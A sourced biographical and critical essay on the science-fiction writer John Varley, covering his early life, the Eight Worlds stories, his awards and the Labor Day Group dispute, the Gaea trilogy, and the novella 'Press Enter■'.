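# John Varley's career as a science-fiction writer

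## Texas, Michigan State and the first sale, 1947–1974

John Herbert Varley (9 August 1947 – 10 December 2025) was an American science-fiction writer, best known for stories in which people change sex at will, store recordings of their memories and come back from death as clones. He won three Hugo Awards and two Nebula Awards, the field's main prizes. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Varley, John*, he was soon considered the most significant new science-fiction writer of the late 1970s. The novelist Michael Swanwick wrote in *John Varley, 1947-2025* (2025), an obituary on his blog Flogging Babel, that Varley's stories were the ones other writers wanted to equal.

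Nearly everything known about Varley's youth comes from his own humorous accounts, written decades later. In *Introduction*, a 2019 essay about his Hugo nominations, he jokingly converted $2.45 of his teenage pocket money into "about $24,500 in 2019 money". The same essay is also the main source for how many publishers refused his first novel and what he earned from his first story. In *The John Varley Reader*, a 2004 retrospective collection, he called his introductions to the stories probably the nearest he would come to an autobiography. At least one much earlier account exists. Author Wars' *An Interview with John Varley* lists a conversation with Daniel DePrez in the August 1977 issue of *Science Fiction Review*, three years after Varley's debut.

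### Nederland

Varley was born in Austin and lived in Fort Worth until 1957, then on the Gulf Coast, where he went to school in Nederland, a small town between Beaumont and Port Arthur. He hated the town and remembered its humidity, its mosquitoes, the stink of five oil refineries and the fact that no black people lived there. New York, where editors chose the stories he read, seemed impossibly far away.

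In 1960 Arthur Green, the librarian at C.O. Wilson Junior High, handed Varley a worn copy of *Red Planet*, one of Robert A. Heinlein's novels for teenagers. Varley read it that evening and again the next day. He told Locus, in *John Varley* (2004), that Heinlein was the first science-fiction writer he read and had influenced probably everything he wrote. Reviewers later called him "the new Heinlein", but he thought the comparison was poor. He told Farrell, in *Shaun Farrell interviews John Varley* (2005), that Heinlein's characters were more competent and surer of themselves than his own, that he could not write such people, and that he and Heinlein would have quarrelled over politics.

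Varley read all the science fiction in the school library and the children's sections in Port Arthur and Beaumont, then searched the adult shelves spine by spine, because he did not know any authors' names. Local newsstands carried six magazines. *Galaxy* and *Analog* cost 50 cents each, *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* (*F&SF*) cost 40, and *Worlds of If*, *Amazing* and *Fantastic* cost 35 each. He mowed lawns to earn the $2.45 a month he needed for all six. He could not afford paperbacks, so he stole thirty or forty, mostly from a grocery store within cycling distance, and stopped when a shopkeeper caught his best friend on the friend's first attempt. One of the stolen books was an Ace Double, a single volume containing two short novels, one of them John Brunner's *Secret Agent of Terra*. Varley did not mention the theft when he had dinner with Brunner in Paris years later.

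He probably learned of the Hugo from the covers of such books. He also wrote a four-page story on a borrowed typewriter and sent it to H. L. Gold, the editor of *Galaxy*, his favourite magazine. Gold returned it with a printed rejection slip on which he had written, "Nice try, but not quite." Varley was overjoyed to hear from him at all. He wrote no other stories before he left school, and in 2019 he could remember nothing about this one.

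Varley then hoped to work in science. Nederland High School had planned a two-year physics course for its best students, but the school board did not renew the contract of the only teacher qualified to teach the second year. By Varley's account, he and two friends from the band's French horn section ended up teaching the first-year class while the biology teacher nominally in charge slept. The band mattered more to him than physics did, and he later named the chapters of his novel *Wizard* after marches. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology rejected him because he had not studied calculus. Several other universities offered him full National Merit Scholarships, which are awarded to high scorers in a nationwide test. He chose Michigan State, in East Lansing, because it was the farthest from southeast Texas.

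### Michigan State and the road

Varley started in physics at Michigan State and switched to English, as the Science Fiction Writers of America's obituary, *In Memoriam*, also notes. Both subjects bored him. Eventually he went only to classes that screened old films, and he once hitch-hiked from Detroit to East Lansing to see *Un Chien Andalou*, the surrealist short that Salvador Dalí worked on. He left after about a year and a half.

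Varley's explanations for leaving Michigan State differ, though both can be true. In 2019 he wrote that academic life had never much appealed to him and that more was happening outside it. In "Accidental Hippies", a piece on his website, he wrote that his long-time girlfriend had left him and he fell into a depression so deep that he could not continue, so he took to the road with his best friend, Chris Kingsley.

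The two friends reached San Francisco in 1967, in time for the Summer of Love, which drew thousands of young people to the Haight-Ashbury district. Varley lived there for a year, at 1354 Haight Street. He did unskilled jobs, ate at a charity mission and begged outside a food market. He also crossed the country several times, avoided the draft, and got stuck at the 1969 Woodstock festival by accident. Discourse Magazine's *John Varley* (2024), an appreciation written for the fiftieth anniversary of his first story, traces much of his fiction to these years, and specifically to the side of the counterculture that prized self-reliance and honest work over drugs. His characters support this reading better than the record of his life does, since Varley himself could not say how he had supported himself for most of that time.

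Varley said he read no science fiction for eight years. He therefore largely missed the New Wave, the 1960s movement whose writers brought literary experiment into the genre. He returned to science fiction after finding by chance a paperback of Larry Niven's *Ringworld* (1970), a novel about an artificial band of land large enough to encircle a star. His copy was the first edition, well known to collectors because Niven had the Earth turning the wrong way. Varley found that writers were doing new and exciting things in a field he had left as a schoolboy, and he wondered whether he could write like that too. He later credited Niven with changing his life as much as the librarian had.

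*Ringworld* had given him an idea of what he might write, but he also needed an income. He had been begging and believed that almost any trade would pay better. "I got into writing for the money," he told *Locus* in 2004, adding that it had worked for a while.

Sources disagree about when and where Varley decided to become a writer. He dated the decision to 1973, which Locus gives as the year he became a full-time writer. SFWA dates it to 1971, after a move to New York. But he told Duke, in *Interview w/ John Varley*, that he started writing while living in Haight-Ashbury, and Discourse Magazine also places the decision in an apartment there. He lived in San Francisco more than once, so he could have decided in one city and started in the other. The eight years he went without reading science fiction do not settle the date. Counted from his arrival in California, they end in 1975, when he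 was already in print, so either the figure is approximate or he had stopped reading the genre before he left Michigan. The timing gives some reason to prefer 1971. If he began in 1973, he had at most eighteen months to write a novel by hand, type it, receive six rejections in succession, and write and sell a story that was on newsstands by July 1974. That was possible, particularly if he wrote the story while publishers still had the novel.

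### *Gas Giant* and "Picnic on Nearside"

The novel was *Gas Giant*. Varley wrote it with a ballpoint pen, typed it up with two carbon copies and sent it to six publishers in turn. All six rejected it, and it was never published. He came to agree with them, and said that a teacher could use it to show beginners everything they should avoid. In continuing to submit it, he was following Heinlein's rules for writers, which he repeated to Duke in 2008: writers should write, finish what they write, send it out, keep sending it out, and not rewrite unless someone asks them to. Heinlein held that anyone who followed these rules could get published. Varley disagreed, and said that a writer also needed at least a little talent.

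He then tried something shorter, the 10,000-word "Picnic on Nearside." Edward L. Ferman, the editor of *F&SF*, bought it for $200. It appeared in the issue for August 1974, the month Varley turned 27.

The story, the first in the Eight Worlds future history, takes place on the Moon long after aliens have made the Earth uninhabitable for humans. The survivors keep to the Farside, the half of the Moon that always faces away from Earth, because from the Nearside they would see the planet they have lost. The main characters, Fox and Halo, are young friends. When Halo has a quick sex change and becomes a woman, Fox worries about what this will do to the friendship and proposes an outing to Old Archimedes, an abandoned settlement on the Nearside. Picnic Wit's *John Varley’s Picnic on the Nearside (1980)* describes how they eat their packed lunch in a tent, off a checkered tablecloth, with napkins,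 washbowls and a tiny electric candelabra, and how Fox suspects Halo of playing at Blondie and Dagwood, the married couple of the newspaper comic strip. They have sex after the meal, but it is a failure.

They have taken Archimedes for deserted, but an old hermit named Lester, the last practising Christian, lives there. He disapproves of their casual attitude to sex and refuses the genetic treatment that would prolong his life, and they understand neither objection. By the end Fox has decided that Lester is "a fool with dignity" who could not bear to see the Nearside abandoned out of fear, and who was himself afraid of the society that had abandoned it. Fox wants to go back there to live, because the younger generation no longer feels the fear that drove people away. Discourse Magazine reads the ending as a picture of how the young people of the 1960s saw their parents. That seems right,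 and it helps explain why the story is gentler than its premise. The catastrophe is over before the story begins, and the rest is an argument about manners, which Lester loses while keeping the reader's respect. Telltale Books' *Picnic on Nearside* praises the same contrast between the hermit's ways and a society where the old taboos no longer make sense.

"Picnic on Nearside" was one of two stories with which Varley made his debut. SFF Remembrance's *Short Story Review* (2024) notes that he appeared in the August 1974 issues of both *F&SF* and *Vertex*. A reader's comment on that review identifies the *Vertex* story as "Scoreboard", calls it terrible and says it has never been reprinted. Varley's 2019 essay doesn't mention it and treats the *F&SF* cheque as the start of his career. The same reader bought that issue of *F&SF* when it was new and did not see at once that Varley would be a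 star. The reviewer, who had already read much of Varley's later short fiction, found "Picnic on Nearside" merely decent.

### Pay and prizes

The $200 payment for 10,000 words came to two cents a word, which Varley remarked was about what magazines had paid in 1939. The August 1974 issue cost 75 cents for 164 pages, according to Author Wars' *Picnic on Nearside*, compared with the 40 cents a copy he had paid as a boy. A writer who sold one story of this length every month would have earned $2,400 a year. Most of the stories Varley had sold by 1978 earned him the same two cents a word.

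Unknown writers nevertheless usually started in the magazines, because an editor risked far less on a story than a publisher did on a novel. All six magazines of Varley's boyhood were still appearing in the summer of 1974, *Vertex* had recently joined them, and publishers also issued paperback anthologies of new fiction. A good story could bring its author a reputation far out of proportion to the fee, largely through three annual awards.

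Readers choose the winners of the Hugo, a silver rocket on a base that changes every year. Anyone who buys a membership in that year's World Science Fiction Convention (Worldcon) may vote, and a cheaper supporting membership lets people vote without attending. The convention first gave Hugos in 1953 and has given them every year since 1955, for work published in the previous year. Each category normally has five finalists.

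The writer and editor Damon Knight founded the Science Fiction Writers of America (SFWA) in 1965. Only professionals vote for its award, the Nebula. The ballot for 1976 suggests how well Varley had placed his first story by selling it to *F&SF*. Of the eleven novelettes on the ballot, six had appeared in that magazine, one in *Galaxy*, and four in books.

*Locus*, the field's trade magazine, polls its readers for the Locus Award. Varley reported that *The John Varley Reader* won the 2005 award for best collection on overall votes, although another book had more first-place votes.

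All three awards classify short fiction by length. A short story has fewer than 7,500 words, a novelette between 7,500 and 17,500, and a novella between 17,500 and 40,000. "Picnic on Nearside" counted as a novelette under these limits.

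## The Eight Worlds stories and the first awards, 1974–1980

Between 1975 and 1980 Varley extended the setting of "Picnic on Nearside" across the solar system in about a dozen more stories and a novel. The Invaders, the aliens who took the Earth, come from gas giants such as Jupiter. They rank whales and dolphins just below themselves and treat all other species as vermin. They came to Earth to protect the whales and killed nobody directly, but they dismantled everything that supported civilisation, and billions died. Humans may no longer go near Earth or Jupiter. They live on eight other planets and moons, including the Moon, Mercury and Pluto, and by the time of the stories most regard the Invasion as dull history.

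People in the Eight Worlds stories owe many of their inventions to the Ophiuchi Hotline, a laser beam of data that seems to come from the star 70 Ophiuchi. Doctors can record a person's memories and store them with a tissue sample. If the person dies, they grow a clone and play the recording into its brain. The clone continues the person's life, with no memory of anything after the last recording. Changing sex is a minor operation. Jo Walton (2010), in *Painting Saturn’s Ring red*, an appreciation of the early stories, notes that height, weight and skin colour have also become matters of taste. Each child has a personal teacher, an adult who moves into a seven-year-old body and grows up again alongside the pupil. On the Moon, an artificial intelligence called the Central Computer monitors everything. People may do almost anything to their bodies, but only one person with a given set of genes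 may be alive at a time.

"Retrograde Summer" (1975), which brought Varley his first Nebula nomination, shows how he used this material. He built the story on the recent discovery that Mercury turns three times in every two orbits. Earlier science-fiction writers had assumed that it always kept the same face to the sun. Varley's colonists have left Mercury as it is and wear skin-tight force fields to survive there. SFF Remembrance calls this approach clever and revolutionary for its time, since people settle the planets by changing themselves instead of spending centuries making each one resemble Earth. The narrator, Timothy, is seventeen and is meeting his sister Jubilant for the first time. An earthquake buries them, and while they wait for rescue she tells him that he is her clone and that their mother used to be their father. Timothy is shocked instead to learn that his parents once tried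 to bring up children together as a couple, which his society regards as a religious perversion.

### "The Phantom of Kansas"

Fox, the boy from "Picnic on Nearside", returned in the February 1976 issue of *Galaxy* as a grown woman and an artist who composes storms. She works in the Kansas disneyland, one of several huge caverns on the Moon that imitate landscapes of the lost Earth. It holds two million buffalo, and she plans to fill it with up to twenty-five tornadoes at once. A reader commenting under Walton's essay quoted a passage in which Fox walks through the disneyland and feels "thirty meters tall with lightning in my hair".

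An unknown man murders her. She wakes in a cloned body and remembers nothing after her last recording. She can therefore help investigate her own murder, but she is useless as a witness because the recording necessarily ended before the crime. She has good reason to be frightened, since the killer is still free and she doesn't know why he killed her.

Walton observes that murder in the Eight Worlds is naturally a property crime, because a victim can have a new body and her old memories. "The Phantom of Kansas" suggests that this rule is slightly too simple, since nobody can restore memories from the time between the last recording and the murder. The Fox who lived through that time is gone, and her replacement has to find out from other people what she did.

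The killer is Fox's clone, a man whom criminals created illegally as part of a kidnapping plot. He and Fox have the same genes, so the Moon's law allows only one of them to live, but Varley treats them as two people because they have had different experiences. They discover that they are fond of each other and leave for Pluto, where the law is less strict. The reader who quoted the Kansas passage loved the tearful ending and called the Central Computer "a big softy".

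In July 1976 *Galaxy* published "Gotta Sing, Gotta Dance", in which two minds share a body. Barnum is a human who lives in the rings of Saturn without a spaceship or spacesuit. Bailey is a symb, an engineered organism that encloses and penetrates a human body, feeds it and recycles its waste, and needs only sunlight and a few trace elements. Bailey is sentient and in constant mental contact with Barnum. Together they compose music unlike anyone else's and sell it to buy the few things they cannot produce. The story includes a scene about marches, and the partners share their names with "Barnum and Bailey's Favorite", a Karl L. King march that Varley's school band had often played. In "Equinoctial" (1977) other human-symb pairs fight a religious war over whether to dye one of Saturn's rings red.

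### *The Ophiuchi Hotline*

The law against duplicate people is also the basis of *The Ophiuchi Hotline* (1977), Varley's first published novel, which opens in 2618. Lilo, a wealthy genetic engineer on the Moon, has experimented with human DNA. The penalty is permanent death, in which the state destroys the criminal's recordings and clones as well as her body. The night before the execution, a politician called Boss Tweed offers to let a clone die in her place. He leads a movement to drive the Invaders off the Earth and staffs it with illegal clones, who dare not betray him because the state would kill them too. Lilo accepts, but Tweed's guard kills her when she tries to escape. A new clone wakes with her memories and also dies trying to escape.

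The next Lilo goes to a secret laboratory on a moon of Jupiter, falls into the planet and meets an Invader, which transports her to a future Earth where a few surviving tribes take her for a god. Tweed sends another Lilo to Pluto. Lilo's lover Cathay, a teacher whom Tweed has also cloned, revives one more from a capsule that Lilo hid near Saturn before her arrest. For Walton, much of the book's interest lies in seeing where the three women, who share a past but now lead separate lives, react alike and where they differ.

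Meanwhile the operators of the Hotline have demanded payment for their data without saying what they want. The Lilo on Pluto sets out to ask them and learns that the beam starts only half a light-year away, a journey of twenty years. The beings she finds there look human but cannot get the body language right. They explain that most species share humanity's fate: the Invaders take their home planet, some faction tries to win it back, and the Invaders then drive the species out of its solar system. The operators sent the data so that humans could survive between the stars. In return they want to live inside human minds and absorb human experience, and if humans refuse, they will turn the symbs into an army.

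The Lilo from the future Earth then appears with a silver cube she has taken from an Invader. The cube can cancel inertia, which would make fast starships possible, and the Invaders let a species have one only when they are about to expel it. The two women find that they share each other's memories and those of the dead clones. The last scene follows the third Lilo, who is travelling slowly towards Alpha Centauri on a converted asteroid and realises that the others will arrive long before her.

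John Clute, in the SF Encyclopedia's entry on Varley, calls this perhaps his finest novel. Walton ranks it below the short stories and thinks it does not quite work because the end is rushed. James Nicoll, in Reactor's *Looking Back at the Work of John Varley, 1947-2025* (2025), calls it an energetic mess with several novels' worth of ideas in 237 pages. The complaint about pace is fair, since the aliens' terms, the cube, the coming expulsion and the shared memories all arrive close together. Walton recommends reading the novel alongside the stories, where many of its minor characters first appeared, because together they form a mosaic of one society.

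### Changing sex

Sex change is part of the background in most of these stories. In "Options" (1979) it is the subject, because the operation has just become cheap and people are still arguing about it. Cleo, a married woman on the Moon, becomes a man called Leo against her husband's wishes. Leo finds out how men live and becomes the husband's best friend. Eventually Leo becomes a woman again and takes the name Nile, one of the new names that belong to neither sex.

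Varley considered himself something of a pioneer in writing about such things, along with Theodore Sturgeon, Cordwainer Smith, Ursula K. Le Guin and Joanna Russ. He heard about these stories most often from women, and for a time there was a rumour that he was a woman himself. The rumour was more plausible because the admired writer James Tiptree, Jr. was really Alice Sheldon. In speeches he sometimes asked the audience whether they would change sex if it were cheap, painless, complete and reversible the next day, and a majority always said yes.

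Varley's treatment of gender has dated in some respects. SFF Remembrance objects that characters in the Eight Worlds change their gender by changing their bodies, whereas real people who change sex do so to make their bodies fit a gender they already have. Varley recalled in 2019 that sex and gender had meant the same thing in 1974, which probably explains the difference. Nicoll now sees the futuristic manners of the stories as "1970s hijinks with bigger tail fins", though he adds that this was hard to notice at the time. A more serious objection concerns the relationships between adults and minors in several stories. SFF Remembrance counts Varley among the worst offenders of a decade in which science fiction too often treated such relationships as harmless.

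### "The new Heinlein"

Earlier writers had often set stories far from Earth, many of them in galactic empires that had forgotten it. According to Clute, Varley's innovation was to bring that displacement close to the present day, and to show a solar system so busy and complex that Earth no longer seemed its natural centre. One novel is set six centuries ahead, but space probes were photographing its worlds as Varley wrote. Clute traces the busy solar system of later books, such as Michael Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers* (1987), as much to Varley as to cyberpunk, the 1980s movement of fiction about computers, crime and altered bodies.

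Swanwick had not yet sold a story when Varley's first ones appeared. In his obituary of Varley on Flogging Babel, he recalled that the number of new ideas in them dazzled other writers. He remembered a splendid city that turns into shacks every night when its inhabitants switch off the holographic fronts. Varley wrote so quickly that some of his stories had to appear under a pseudonym. At a convention in those years, Swanwick was talking to Isaac Asimov, already one of the most famous writers in the field, when Varley walked past with a crowd of fans behind him. Asimov looked after him sadly and predicted that in ten years everyone would be asking who Isaac Asimov was.

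Swanwick wrote that for almost a decade Varley seemed to be the new Robert Heinlein. The comparison suits Varley's methods, since Heinlein too had fitted separate stories into a future history and let readers infer its customs from how people behaved. Clute also hears Heinlein in the optimism of the Eight Worlds, which persists although humanity has lost its home planet. The label reflected Varley's standing as well, and a reader replying to Walton remembered that the field was always looking for a "next Heinlein" and that Varley deserved the title more than most who held it.

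### Losing and winning

His income did not match this reputation. He could not have afforded to attend the Nebula banquet in Los Angeles in 1976, when "Retrograde Summer" was on the ballot. The next year he had two of the four finalists for the Hugo for best novelette, "The Phantom of Kansas" and "Gotta Sing, Gotta Dance". Charles N. Brown, the publisher of *Locus*, urged him to withdraw one to avoid splitting the vote. Varley felt that this would not be right, and kept both in. He lost to Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man", but did not much mind because he was so honoured to be on the same ballot as Asimov and Le Guin. In 2019 he still thought that "The Phantom of Kansas" was the better story.

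Varley lost two awards at the 1978 Worldcon in Phoenix. "In the Hall of the Martian Kings", in which he found a way to put intelligent life back on Mars, lost to Spider and Jeanne Robinson's "Stardance", and "Air Raid" lost to Harlan Ellison's "Jeffty Is Five". He said both winners had a depth of feeling that his own entries lacked. He had travelled from Eugene, Oregon, in the back of an old car and spent the first night on a friend's floor, but he missed the ceremony because he could not afford a membership.

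The novella "The Persistence of Vision", which *F&SF* had published in March 1978, had the feeling Varley admired in those winners. A hitch-hiker in a decaying America comes upon Keller, a commune whose adults are all deaf and blind. They have developed several levels of communication by touch, each richer than the one before. He learns the simpler ones and is happy there, but leaves when he understands that he will never reach the highest because he can see and hear. On the last night of 1999 he decides to go back, and finds that the adults have vanished and nobody can say how. Their children, who were born with sight and hearing, have made themselves blind and deaf, and he joins them.

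The story won the Nebula and the Hugo for best novella. Varley's publisher flew him to New York for the Nebula. He could not afford to travel to the Hugo ceremony in Brighton, England, so his friend Dean Ing, another writer, brought the trophy home for him. Varley wept when he typed the last page and again when he reread the story in 2019. He called it the best thing he had ever written and the story people would remember him for, if they remembered him at all. More readers told him it had changed their lives than said so about all his other stories combined. One of Walton's readers reread it decades later and was troubled by the narrator's relationship with an underage girl, which the commune accepts without question.

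"The Barbie Murders" (1978) was a Hugo finalist in the same year and won the Locus Award for best novelette. Its detective, Anna Louise Bach, is a police officer on the Moon who must find a killer in a community whose members have all had surgery to look exactly alike. Varley conceded that a DNA test would now identify the murderer. He had invented Bach for plots too grim for the Eight Worlds, and only his last novel, *Irontown Blues* (2018), placed her firmly in that setting.

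The Eight Worlds stories made Varley's name, but SFF Remembrance points out that none of them won a Hugo or a Nebula. It suggests that this is because no single story explains how the whole society works. The Locus Awards lend the idea some support. In 1979 the readers of *Locus* chose *The Persistence of Vision*, the book named after the novella, as the year's best collection. Six of its nine stories belong to the Eight Worlds, so people did vote for these stories when they could read them together. This is weak evidence, however, because it is only one book and the novella must have helped it win.

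### The Labor Day Group

In his February 1981 book column in *F&SF*, the novelist and critic Thomas M. Disch reviewed three anthologies of the best stories of 1979 and asked whether writers of Varley's generation cared too much about awards. Black Gate's *Thomas M. Disch on the Best Science Fiction of 1979* (2016) reprints his opening argument. Disch wrote that the anthologies overlapped so much with the award shortlists that the editors were probably choosing stories they expected voters to nominate. He then named a set of younger authors, including Varley, George R. R. Martin, Vonda McIntyre and Orson Scott Card, and called them the Labor Day Group, after the September holiday weekend when Worldcon traditionally took place.

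Disch had belonged to the New Wave and believed that his juniors had learned the wrong lesson from its failure. They had seen serious literary ambition sell badly in the 1970s and concluded that "a competent entertainment engineer" could do very well. He argued that they wrote to please fans and rarely showed personal vision, and that anyone who consciously set out to win an award was liable "to confuse literature with bowling". As evidence he cited Martin's 1980 acceptance speech, in which Martin admitted that he had lusted after a Hugo since his first Worldcon. Todd Mason (2016), in *"The Labor Day Group" by Thomas Disch*, recalls that the column caused considerable controversy.

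In his 2019 essay, Varley answered that he had sometimes hoped a story would win a Hugo but had never changed a word to please the voters. When the column appeared, he had been to only one Worldcon, in Phoenix, and could not afford a badge for it. He also wondered whether Disch was envious because he had nine Nebula nominations for his fiction and no wins, but conceded that this might be unfair. Varley remembered having stories in all three anthologies, but the contents lists in Black Gate show only one of his stories, "Options", which appears in two of them.

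Martin (1981) replied more fully in *Literature, Bowling, and the Labor Day Group*, a speech to a Los Angeles fan club. He accused Disch of circular reasoning for apparently picking the group from the anthologies' contents pages and then remarking on how it dominated them. Most of the supposed engineers produced far too little to fit the description, although Martin conceded that Varley and Card were fairly prolific. But he agreed that the group existed. Its members had grown up on Heinlein's novels for teenagers and come of age during the Vietnam War, and they were trying to combine the colour of traditional science fiction with the literary ambitions of the New Wave. That describes Varley well, although he had missed most of the New Wave while on the road.

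Both men denied that they had written for votes, and nothing in the record contradicts them. Disch had also claimed that the clubbishness of the field and its awards had unduly influenced these writers, which could be true even of a sincere author. But Varley is a poor example. He had sold his stories for two cents a word to magazines whose readers he had hardly met. The story that won him the Hugo ends with its hero giving up his sight and hearing, far from the simple problems and wholesome characters that Disch thought the market rewarded.

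## The Gaea trilogy and "Press Enter■", 1979–1987

Varley turned to novels in the late 1970s because, as James Nicoll explains in Reactor, what money there was in writing was in novels. He then wrote the Gaea trilogy, which consists of *Titan* (1979), *Wizard* (1980) and *Demon* (1984). It is set inside a living world orbiting Saturn and is separate from his Eight Worlds stories. The astronaut Cirocco Jones discovers this world, goes to work for the mind that rules it and finally makes war on that mind.

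### *Titan*

*Titan*, Varley's second novel, ran as a serial in *Analog* from January to April 1979 and came out as a book the same year. It begins in 2025, when the seven crew members of the American ship *Ringmaster* reach Saturn and find an unknown moon. They provisionally name it Themis, after one of the Titans of Greek myth. The book's title refers to those Titans, not to Saturn's largest moon, Titan. As they get closer, the crew see that Themis is a hollow wheel 1,300 kilometres across. Engineers had proposed much smaller spinning wheels, called Stanford toruses, as space habitats. The spin presses everything inside against the rim, as gravity would.

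Cables from the wheel seize the ship and pull it apart. Jones, the commander, wakes alone and naked inside the rim, among plants and animals she has never seen. She finds Gaby Plauget, the ship's astronomer, and together they look for the others. The doctor, Calvin, is living inside a blimp, an intelligent gasbag a kilometre long that talks in whistles. He eventually decides to stay with it for good. Jones discovers that she can speak the musical language of the Titanides, who resemble centaurs. The Titanides are constantly at war with the birdlike Angels. Both peoples feel an impulse to fight whenever they are near each other, and neither knows why.

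The Titanides explain that the wheel is alive and that Gaea, the mind that controls it, lives in the hub, 600 kilometres overhead. Jones, Gaby and the pilot, Gene, set out to climb the support cables to reach her. Gene becomes more and more erratic. He rapes Gaby and leaves her for dead, then rapes Jones, but Gaby has survived and rescues her. The two women go on climbing for months. High in one of the spokes they meet their crewmate April, who has been turned into an Angel and can now hardly bear company.

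Gaea appears to them as a frumpy middle-aged woman. She is very old, and some of the lesser minds that govern regions of the rim have rebelled against her. One of the rebels captured the ship and altered its crew. Gaea has also been watching television from Earth and has become obsessed with old Hollywood films. She concluded from war films that humans would eventually attack, so she set the Titanides and the Angels against each other for practice. She offers Jones a long life and unusual powers in return for serving as her agent on the rim, with the title of Wizard. Jones accepts on condition that the war stops.

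That bargain is less secure than it looks, since Gaea could presumably restart the war as easily as she ended it. John Clute, in the SF Encyclopedia, calls the opening of the trilogy exuberant, and its blimps and musical centaurs fit that description. But the first book already contains two rapes, and in it Gaea makes her subjects kill each other as a rehearsal.

### *Wizard* and *Demon*

In *Wizard*, people from Earth have begun to trade with Gaea. She can offer them miraculous biotechnology, and they have nothing tangible that she wants, but she is bored and humans amuse her, at least when she prods them. Nicoll remarks that prudent people would have avoided or even destroyed her. Jones has to mediate between careless visitors and a god who is probably mad.

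By *Demon* she has decided she will never be free until she brings Gaea down. The war that follows involves many species, as well as zombies and a giant replica of Marilyn Monroe that runs on Gaea's power. Clute finds the war over-elaborate and reports that critics have compared the destruction of the Monroe figure to the death of King Kong. He also repeats a charge that the plots were self-absorbed fantasies, as if set in virtual reality, and thinks it applies best to this third book. Both the war and the Monroe figure do have a basis in *Titan*, where Gaea has learned about people from films and expects a war because she has seen so many on screen.

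Nicoll finds *Wizard* much more cheerful than *Demon* and blames the change on Varley's experience of Hollywood between the two books. The story would probably have darkened anyway, since Jones has to turn against the employer she agreed to serve at the end of *Titan*. Readers who commented on Nicoll's article disagreed about the trilogy. One, who was given *Titan* as a teenager, devoured all three books. Another admired the trilogy and laughed at some of its scenes but found it "bitter and sour".

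The most serious objections concern the female characters. Nicoll says the trilogy includes many lesbians and bisexual women, which was uncommon forty years ago, but that Varley seems to have designed them to please men. He also warns that love interests throughout Varley's fiction tend to be "alarmingly young". A third commenter, who had read the field's big names as a young black girl, remembered hating *Titan* and asked why writers of that period believed that sexual assault made women complete. Her objection has some force, because the assaults happen during the climb that wins Jones her new powers.

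*Titan* was the most successful of the three. According to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *John Varley Chronology*, it won the 1980 Locus Award for best science-fiction novel and *Analog*'s readers' poll, and was a finalist for the Hugo and the Nebula. *Wizard* was a Hugo finalist and came fourth in the Locus poll. *Demon* was not on the Hugo or Nebula ballot, but it came second in the Locus poll, so its darker tone did not drive those readers away.

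Varley was at home in Eugene, Oregon, when Worldcon presented the 1980 Hugos in Boston. *Titan* and his novelette "Options" were both nominated. At about five o'clock Harlan Ellison, who had beaten him in 1978, phoned to say he had heard from someone with inside information that Varley had won both. When his editor, John Silbersack, called from Boston a little later, Varley told him he had already heard the news. After a long silence, Silbersack said that Varley had lost both and asked who had told him otherwise. Varley would not name Ellison. Ellison then called back to apologize profusely, and was especially generous to him from then on. Varley told only a few friends until after Ellison's death, when he published the story in his 2019 essay. He wrote that he had forgiven Ellison but that it had hurt.

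### "The Pusher" and "Blue Champagne"

Varley's short story "The Pusher", published in *F&SF* in October 1981, won the Locus Award and his second Hugo. He called it pure science fiction with a twist ending, something he had never tried before. Mike Ashley later included it in *The Mammoth Book of Time Travel SF*. Varley received the Hugo at the 1982 Worldcon in Chicago, the only time he was handed one in person. The story was also a Nebula finalist, but Lisa Tuttle won and refused the award in protest at campaigning by another finalist, George Guthridge, and by Edward Ferman of *F&SF*, who had sent copies of stories to the voters. Varley said that nobody else had ever refused a Nebula.

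His novella "Blue Champagne", published in the anthology *New Voices 4*, was also nominated for a Hugo at the Chicago Worldcon. It lost to Poul Anderson's "The Saturn Game" but won the Locus Award for best novella. Varley describes it in his essay as a story about human needs and desires that persist whatever technology comes along.

### "Press Enter■"

"Press Enter■", a novella in the May 1984 issue of *Asimov's*, is a murder mystery set in contemporary Los Angeles. Its narrator, Victor Apfel, is a middle-aged recluse with epilepsy. His captors treated him badly when he was a prisoner in the Korean War, and he came home fearing and hating Asians. One day he gets a recorded telephone call offering a reward if he goes to the house next door and deals with what he finds there. Apfel would like to ignore the call, but it comes again every ten minutes, according to Hooper's Fantasy Literature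 review, *Press Enter by John Varley*.

Victor finds his neighbour, Charles Kluge, dead at a computer keyboard. The house holds dozens of personal computers and barrels of illegal drugs. A message on a screen invites anyone who wants to know more to press enter, and when the police do, an interactive suicide note starts. According to Writing Atlas' *Press Enter ■*, a little man made of pixels shoots himself in the head, which frightens Victor so much that he shivers all night.

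The detective in charge, Osborne, has nobody who can understand Kluge's software, so he sends to Caltech for Lisa Foo, a young Vietnamese immigrant who arrives in a silver Ferrari. The feminist theorist Donna Haraway gives the fullest reading of the story in *The Promises of Monsters* (1992), arguing that Foo is its real centre although Victor tells it. Haraway also points out that all the characters' names come from computing. "Apfel" is German for apple, the Lisa was an Apple computer, Osborne made early portable machines, and a kluge is a clumsy improvised repair.

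The wars in Southeast Asia shaped Foo's family history. Her grandmother was Chinese, and a Japanese soldier raped her in Hanoi in 1942. Foo's mother died in the Tet offensive of 1968, when Foo was ten. Foo survived on the streets of Saigon, where an American major sexually exploited her while claiming to protect her. She refused to leave with him when the city fell, ended up in the Khmer Rouge's work camps in Cambodia and escaped to Thailand. The major, by then dying of cancer, brought her to the United States. At first Victor sees her as a racist wartime cartoon of a Japanese enemy. They become lovers, and each learns what war did to the other.

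#### How the mind appears

Varley introduces the idea of a thinking machine gradually. In the first scenes, the computers do only what a programmer could have arranged in advance. Kluge could have set one of them to dial Victor's number and display the note.

The next discoveries show how much power a person can have through computers alone. A large sum appears in Victor's bank account, and neither the police nor the tax authorities have any record of Kluge. Danielson's *Review of Press Enter_ by John Varley* lists what Kluge had been doing from his house, including spying on his neighbours, breaking into government systems and stealing large amounts of money. So far, the events still have a human explanation. Foo, who is as skilled as Kluge, is also drawn to the power her talent gives her over other people, and she understands that it could corrupt her.

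Foo then follows Kluge's trail into networks that began as military computer projects. The connections between these machines have multiplied until the system has a life of its own, which nobody designed. Haraway calls this an emergent property, one that belongs to a whole system and to none of its parts. Conversations between Foo and Victor about computers and brains prepare the reader for this idea. Individual brain cells cannot think, but if enough connections between them can produce thought, enough connections between computers might do the same.

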